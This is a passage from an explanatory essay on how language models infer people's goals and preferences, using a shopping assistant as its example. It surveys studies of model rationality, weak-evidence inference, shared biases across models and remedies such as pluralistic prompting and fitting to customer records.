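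This is more reassuring when people are communicating than when they are only acting. A shopper who says "just oat milk, please" expects the listener to draw the usual conclusions and chooses words accordingly, so an assistant that interprets the request as another person would is likely to be right. But a shopper who grabs whatever is at eye level isn't trying to tell anyone anything, and a human observer could misread that choice too. The experiment had no record of what the people choosing the sweets liked, so the 0.97 measures only agreement with human observers.

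Both results also depend on written reasoning. Without it, GPT-4o's correlation with human observers fell to 0.65 for sweets and 0.51 for shocks. Role-play likelihoods involve no written reasoning, so they may show neither the tidy model of human choice nor the close agreement with human observers.

### What newer models choose for themselves

Most of the later studies examine what models choose for themselves, not what they predict people will choose. These studies are indirect evidence of what models assume about people, though models' own choices and their predictions were similar in Liu and colleagues' tests. When GPT-4o made the gambling choices itself, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value.

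*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model took the gamble.

| Model | Gamble worth more | Worth the same | Gamble worth less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 28 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97 | 38 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 32 | 11 |
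| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 57 | 54 |

The newer models mostly followed expected value and tended to choose the sure amount when the two options had equal expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains by default. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found that models play closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people do in games that depend on guessing others' guesses, but also split money more fairly and cooperate more often. These differences persisted across generations of models. A language model may therefore assume by default that people are both kinder and more calculating than they really are.

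*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend on classic psychology questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer, which violates the standard theory of rational choice, to one of six questions, while the larger and newer Claude 3 Opus did so on four. On ten questions about probability and evidence, stronger models were more rational, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. The study only covers models up to about 2024 and includes only six preference questions. The conflict with the gambling results may also come from the tasks, since a famous puzzle and a plain table of payoffs could lead a model to draw on different parts of its training text.

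A language model can make the same choice as a person while weighing price and quality differently. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models a sentence about the occasion for a purchase, then had them choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, such as jam. According to a theory supported by earlier experiments on people, calling the purchase a treat, for example, should make a person pay less attention to price and more to quality. Across five comparisons of cues, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the cue suggested pleasure as when it suggested a practical errand. But when the researchers slightly varied the products' price and quality in tests of ten of the models, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both predicted shifts in attention. An assistant built on such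 a model might correctly expect someone buying a treat to choose the premium jam, but wrongly predict how that person would respond if its price went up.

When given no cue about the occasion, the models made choices much closer to those they made for a treat than to those for an errand. So a model that plays an ordinary shopper may be too ready to pay for quality. If the shopper then chooses the standard jam, the assistant could infer that they are unusually concerned about money.

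### Twelve Tenits or eleven Tanas

A model can also infer a preference from choices that barely reveal one. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that they were worth the same. The prompt added that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, and so on. Anyone who wants more money would choose that way, so the choices show almost nothing about which currency people like, only that they don't value a Tana much more than a Tenit.

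The models then chose between a lottery, which paid ten units of one currency or the other, and a fixed amount in a single currency. They took the fixed amount more often when it was in the currency that people had "preferred". The effect was about as large as in a companion experiment where people chose fewer Tenits over more Tanas, which is real evidence that they liked Tenits. Yechiam and Tarabeih reviewed GPT-4o's written answers and found that GPT-4o had inferred a preference for the currency itself in every run.

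A Bayesian would compare how probable the choice is under each goal. With one unit of reward per unit of currency and a $\beta$ of 1, someone with no favourite takes 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas with probability 0.73. Someone who values Tenits 10% more makes the same choice with probability 0.90, so one such choice should favour "likes Tenits" by only about 1.2 to 1. A shopper's choice of two cartons of oat milk over one of soya at the same price is similarly weak evidence of liking oats.

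The experiment probably overstates the error. The prompt also told the models that people "tend to treat them differently" and used the word "prefer", which many human readers would take as a hint that people like one currency more. Both models are also old. Another experiment is harder to dismiss. Yechiam and Tarabeih described how people had accepted or rejected a series of bets, and the models imitated the reported behaviour about equally whether the sample was 43 people or 10,583. An assistant this insensitive to the amount of evidence could infer about as much from one carton of oat milk as from a year of shopping.

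### A designer's list and a model's defaults

A designer's list of possible goals isn't neutral either. A designer who has never had to avoid dairy may leave that goal out. A language model's training text describes far more kinds of people than any designer has met. Even a badly biased model usually assigns an unusual goal some probability, which the shopper's answers can then raise. In Arcanjo and colleagues' tests on real choices, a language model's prior worked much better than no prior.

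Because the model's candidate goals are written in words, people can also inspect them for bias. A shop could print the candidate goals for a thousand baskets and count how often an allergy appears. It could also change only the shopper's name and see whether the goals change. By contrast, to find what is missing from a designer's list of weights, someone has to think of the missing feature first.

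The argument against using the language model is that its bias reaches further. A designer's blind spot affects one shop, but thousands of shops may use the same model and overlook the same customers. Switching to another supplier's model may not help much. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) studied ten families of models that screened job applicants, and found that post-training increased agreement between them and was associated with fewer callbacks for older applicants.

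*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations don't by themselves show that the models share biases about the world, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

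The same model may propose the goals, score them and judge the products. Four steps that each work for 90% of shoppers give the earlier overall figure of 66% if their failures are independent. If every step fails for the same 10% of shoppers, the assistant works for the other 90%, which is better on average, but repairing a single step doesn't help those 10%. For example, if the model rarely proposes allergies, adding "has a dairy allergy" to the list by hand won't help a shopper when the model also scores an allergy as unlikely unless the shopper mentions it, and judges milk powder to be acceptable.

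Shared errors do the most damage when one step is meant to check another. A judge whose errors are independent of the proposer's might miss only one bad basket in ten, while a judge that shares the proposer's assumption will approve nearly all of them. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly errors correlate across the steps of a goal-inferring assistant. One test would be to replace the model at one step at a time and see whether the same shoppers still get the wrong food.

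Bias at the judging step can override a goal that the assistant has inferred correctly. *Whose Norms?* (2026) gave models situations in which a personal preference conflicts with a cultural norm, such as a duty of hospitality. On average, the models favored the preference 24.4% of the time when it was trivial and 23.5% when it was strong. An assistant that gives a strong preference no more weight than a trivial one is ignoring something the person has told it, even though following the norm can be reasonable, as when a guest has good reason to eat what the host serves. The models differed widely, with Mistral almost always following the norm and Llama often allowing the preference.

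Users can also notice a model's agenda, and one participant in the OPEN study complained about it. They are less likely to notice when the model leaves out their goal, an omission that is more likely because language models tend to repeat their most common ideas.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

The simplest remedy for a narrow prior is to ask the model for several points of view. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a language model generate multiple perspectives within each demographic group, instead of one typical member. On two sets of questions about opinions and values, this reduced the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with an earlier method. Giving the groups equal weight worked better overall than weighting them by size. An assistant could similarly generate reasons why several pensioners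 might buy oat milk, although predicting a population's opinions is easier than finding one pensioner's goal.

Mixing models helps a little. Mehri and colleagues drew each simulated conversation at random from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, which lowered the divergence from 0.25 to 0.23 on coding and from 0.47 to 0.46 on writing. Mixing two models that behaved alike, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, did worse than Gemma alone.

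Changing the prompt can reduce some reasoning errors. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o answer a set of lotteries together instead of one at a time, it copied people's reported behaviour only where doing so didn't lower the expected value. Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor, which made their answers modestly more rational. That instruction suits a financial adviser, but it would make a likelihood less accurate if the people being modelled aren't rational.

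The most direct way to correct a bad likelihood is to fit it to records of what people do. Liu and colleagues note that simple machine-learning models trained on the gambling data had already captured people's choices well, and that a language model trained on the same data did about equally well. But such training may not transfer. Peng, Gui and colleagues also built twins on Centaur, a language model trained on human behaviour in many experiments, and it did worse than GPT-4.1 on their new questions. They caution that the cause may be the older Llama model underlying Centaur, or how they formatted the questions.

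A shop could fit its likelihoods to records of its own customers' choices. It could compare the language model's estimates of how often people with a dairy allergy buy oat milk, or mention the allergy, with how often they actually do. This requires some shoppers whose goals the shop already knows, such as those who have listed an allergy in their account. These shoppers may also be the most likely to mention it, so even their records could lead the assistant to underestimate the chance that a shopper who doesn't mention an allergy has one.
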